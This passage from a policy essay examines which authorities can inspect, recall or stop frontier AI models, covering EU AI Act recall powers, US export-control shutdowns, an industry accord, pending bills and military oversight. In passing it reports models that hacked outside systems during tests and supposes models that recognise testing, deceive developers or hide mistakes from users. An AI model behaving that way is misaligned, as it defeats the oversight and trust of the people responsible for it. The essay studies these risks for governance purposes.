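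Adding staged cases, however many, would not solve the problem of a model that recognises when it is being tested. Testers would also have to compare its test results with records of what it did in real operations, as Hsu and Arnesen did with commercial work. For a model on a classified network, the government holds those records, and the developer may be unable to see them.

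## Which public authorities can inspect or stop a model

Two public authorities can take a frontier model off the commercial market. The European Commission has had this power since August 2026 but hasn't used it. The US government used its power once, in June, under rules meant to control exports. Both powers are limited within a military's own networks, where those who can stop a model are mostly the people who wanted it.

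### Europe can request a recall

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act on developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model through an API or its source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. Under Article 93, it can then "request" that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

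Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". It can request a recall on the broader ground that one is "necessary and appropriate", although a court would presumably want similar evidence.

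The fine is probably large enough to make a developer comply. At Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion, 3% is about $2 billion. If a fifth of that revenue came from the EU and Anthropic kept 80% of its EU revenue by offering older models, withdrawing a model there would take about nine months to cost as much as the fine. But the withdrawal would apply only in the EU, so American customers and the developer's own staff could keep using the model.

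The Commission may soon open the first investigations. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the models that had broken into outside systems during tests. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Act does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, as the Commission explains in *Scope and objectives*. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption fits OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never meant to release, better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had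 apparently begun to release before the hack. If the exemption covers both, the Commission can inspect what a developer sells but not the internal work in which the worst known accidents of 2026 happened.

### A stop order based on export controls

In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The Trump administration wanted a say in such decisions, and on 2 June the president signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before other trusted partners get it. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

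The review concerns a model's hacking ability. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to create secret tests of this ability and set the score above which the review applies, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that deceived its developer but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify for review. Developers may decline the review, but TechTarget doubted that companies bidding for federal contracts would feel free to do so.

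Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, long before the agencies' deadline for the tests. When officials became worried about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, under which giving a foreigner access to a technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone only because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked its users' nationality could comply with the same controls and keep serving every American customer, including the Pentagon.

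In a letter that Senator Mark Warner's office released as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five Democratic senators objected to how the administration had used this power. They pointed out that Commerce and Anthropic had settled the matter privately, and that OpenAI had also limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with officials. They asked which legal powers the administration relied on, how a company could contest a decision, and whether officials kept records of changes they had asked developers to make. They also warned that customers who can't predict such orders may choose Chinese models. The senators accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, but they objected to the lack of rules.

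### What the companies promised the White House

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Staff monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use, and make sure that they don't hack anything unintentionally.
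2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The layers of oversight resemble those in a bank, where auditors check the people who manage risk, but a bank also answers to a regulator that can close it. Under the accord, word of a problem goes only as far as the company's own directors, and the reported terms don't require anyone to tell the government or the public. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

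Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties and mentions later laws only as a possibility. It also does not address the pace of development, although several signatories had earlier called for a slowdown. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks thought the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

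A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

### The bills in Congress

Several bills would replace this improvised system. They differ mainly in who could block a model and how much that person would have to show first.

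| Proposal | Who could block a model | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Secure AI Act | Nobody | The NSA gets access but can only advise |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | The model is superintelligent or has a listed "precursor" trait |

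Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with other members on 23 July. It would require transparency reports, outside audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, gives the most detailed account of the bill. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The first order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. The power to suspend internal use is the most valuable of all these powers, existing and proposed, because a developer could otherwise comply with an order and still run its most capable model in-house.

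A developer that broke a Section 8 order would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Withdrawing a leading model would cost Anthropic about $37 million a day if it kept 80% of its revenue, so paying $10 million a day would be cheaper than obeying. The main deterrent would be the criminal penalty for people who deliberately break an order.

The secretary would also have to find that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill defines a catastrophe as one incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion in property damage. None of the break-ins in 2026 came close to that. Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. The bill would limit the executive as well as developers, so an order like June's would need a different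 justification.

Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause that overrides some state laws. Under the draft, the government would have to convince a court before it could block a model. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic has good reason to want that protection after June. But the model would presumably stay on sale while the judge decided, whereas Commerce got Fable 5 switched off within hours. The FRONTIER Act's procedure seems better suited to an emergency, because the secretary acts first and then has to defend the decision at an expedited hearing.

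Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA a new model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the developer could then release the model whatever the NSA found. A developer that refused access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. Anthropic takes in $100,000 of revenue about every 47 seconds.

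Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). As the title shows, Reason thinks those traits would cover models people already use, which is a serious practical objection. But the ban would not require anyone to prove that a particular model was about to cause a disaster, a requirement that defeats most powers to stop a model.

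Congress had passed none of these by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Semafor thought only a narrower bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting, had a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would deal with catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.

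### Who can stop a military model

Stopping a model inside the US military is legally simple. A commander can tell staff not to use it, the defence secretary can ban it across the Pentagon, as Hegseth did with Claude, and the president can overrule both. Almost no one outside that chain of command has the legal power to do the same.

The best-known limit is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military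 needs. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions.

"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The United States told a UN meeting in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and doesn't require manual control. Someone who decides where and when to launch a weapon may therefore have exercised enough judgment even if the weapon picks its own target an hour later. This flexibility is sensible for a ship's missile defences, which may have to react faster than a person can. It also makes the term a poor safeguard, because the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for each of its own weapons.

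A bigger gap is that the review for autonomous weapons doesn't apply when a model like Claude or ChatGPT recommends a target and an officer approves it, however quickly, because a person has selected the target. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for, but not the uses American forces reportedly made of Claude.

Trump ordered an update of the directive in June. The Pentagon can revise it without asking Congress, though the National Defense Authorization Act for 2024 requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change. These acts, which Congress passes each year, contain most of the other law on military AI. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. It also states that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision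 to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess and oversee its AI models, and a committee to study the effects of much more advanced AI.

These provisions help Congress learn what the Pentagon is doing, but they don't let a committee shut down a model. Congress could stop a particular use by forbidding spending on it, but the ban would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. That process is far too slow for a model that has just begun to misbehave.

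### The European exclusion and the talks at the UN

The EU cannot recall AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because *Article 2* of the AI Act exempts them, whoever supplies them. *Recital 24* justifies the exemption by citing the EU treaties and international law as the proper framework for military AI. A system that also has civilian uses remains covered for those uses. The Commission could therefore make Mistral recall a faulty model from French companies while France's armed forces kept running their own copy on French computers.

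National security is also harder to separate from ordinary policing than from commerce. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, warns that the line between national and public security is unclear in practice. A government would therefore have some room to keep a tool beyond the Commission's reach by calling its purpose national security.

International law adds little for now. Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block a result. Its mandate ran until the convention's review conference, due in November 2026, and the UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by the end of that year. In a General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 countries supported a resolution urging the group to finish its work, while the United States and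 Russia voted against it. A new protocol to the convention would bind only the countries that accepted it, and only from six months after the twentieth acceptance. No treaty will therefore limit the Pentagon's use of AI soon. Prospects for a general agreement on AI safety are no better. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on it, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

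### Who would know that something was wrong

A public authority can't stop a model over a fault it doesn't know about. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face in July from Hugging Face itself, five days before OpenAI published its own account. A military has more reason to keep such an incident secret, and the victims might not know what had attacked them.

| Channel | What it can reach | What secrecy keeps from it |
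|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information suits | Contracts and other government records | Classified passages, trade secrets, anything only the developer holds |
| Congress | Reports and briefings, some of them classified | Whatever officials leave out |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all records of their department | Operations that the secretary puts off limits |
| Outside auditors | The developer's tests, records and staff | How the military uses its copy |

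Anyone can file a freedom-of-information suit, and The Intercept's supplied most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's AI contracts. But a journalist has to know what to ask for, and the answer can take a year or more. Contracts also show only what a model is allowed to do, so a suit would be very unlikely to reveal that a model had started inventing intelligence reports.

Members of Congress can see much more, but the minority party can't normally issue subpoenas to compel answers. All five signatories of the August letter belonged to the minority, including Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, so they could only ask for a reply within 30 days. Members who receive a classified briefing can act on a problem it reveals, but they may be unable to build public support for doing so because they can't tell voters about it.

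The Pentagon's inspector general is probably the best placed of the four. Its investigators have security clearances and can ask for nearly any record. However, the law lets the defence secretary block an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence if national security requires it, and Congress then learns only that the inquiry was blocked. Inspectors general can recommend that a department stop using a model but can't make it do so. They also depend on the president for their jobs, and he dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

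An outside auditor working inside the developer could find a fault before either the developer or the Pentagon was willing to mention it. METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest examples. But Anthropic had no record of what military users did with Claude Gov, so an auditor there couldn't have seen that use either. Auditors would need clearances and the Pentagon's consent to examine evidence of military use, and the accord's third layer doesn't provide for that.

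Employees often know about safety problems before the authorities do. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the companies signed the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. The FRONTIER Act would require faster incident reports, within 72 hours even if nobody had been harmed. But it would override parts of the state laws and contains no whistleblower protections of its own. Officials acting under it would also have no power to demand documents or testimony, so they would have to rely on the developer to explain a model's escape.

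Congress could fix this by creating an independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines air crashes. The Canary Institute's commentary describes a weaker version that the government tried for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. That board published a useful inquiry into a break-in at Microsoft, but it had no subpoena power and was not established by statute. The administration dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while the board was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

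### When the customer is also the inspector

The NSA, which helps design the government's tests of new models, is part of the Pentagon and hacks foreign computers as part of its work. A model that scores dangerously well on its hacking test is therefore also one it would like to use. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* lists the Pentagon itself among the departments in the review section of Trump's order. Clayton, who leads the new Super Intelligence Force, also oversees the intelligence agencies, which are among the most eager buyers of these models.

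A government in this position might be too lenient with a model it needs or too strict with a supplier it dislikes. It might also keep a fault secret because disclosing it would reveal a weakness in American systems to enemies. The Commerce Department recalled Anthropic's models while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. It let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the restrictions for everyone. Nothing public shows that the dispute influenced the recall, but without published standards nobody can rule it out, which is a problem even if the officials acted honestly.

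The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies after years of complaints that the commission was too lenient. A similar split for AI would give the power to stop a model to an agency that doesn't buy or promote models. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by choosing the Commerce Department over the Pentagon. But Commerce also promotes American exports, and the official in charge would be a political appointee whom the secretary could dismiss at will. If that official wanted to suspend a model during a war, the defence secretary would object, and the president would settle the matter in private.

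Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that a customer with access sees faults that outsiders miss. The Pentagon knows how a model has failed when handling secret intelligence, and it had risk scores for Claude Gov that Anthropic couldn't see. Its own people may die if a model fails. The US Navy writes the safety rules for its nuclear reactors, independently of the civilian regulator, and by its own account has never had a reactor accident. Self-regulation can work when the operator is competent, suffers from its own mistakes and lets safety staff overrule commanders.

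The reply is strongest for faults that hurt the user. Soldiers will soon notice a model that gives wrong grid references, and they will complain. They are less likely to notice one that wrongly flags foreign civilians, who can't complain to the Pentagon, or one that hides its mistakes from its users. The Navy built its reactor safety culture over decades, under officials who could refuse to let a ship sail. Hegseth, by contrast, has told his department to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

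The Pentagon's access is still too valuable to give up. Congress could require the military to send its records of serious model failures, with operational details removed, to investigators who have security clearances and work for neither the Pentagon nor the developer. These investigators would see faults now hidden from outsiders, and their work would not depend on keeping the model running.
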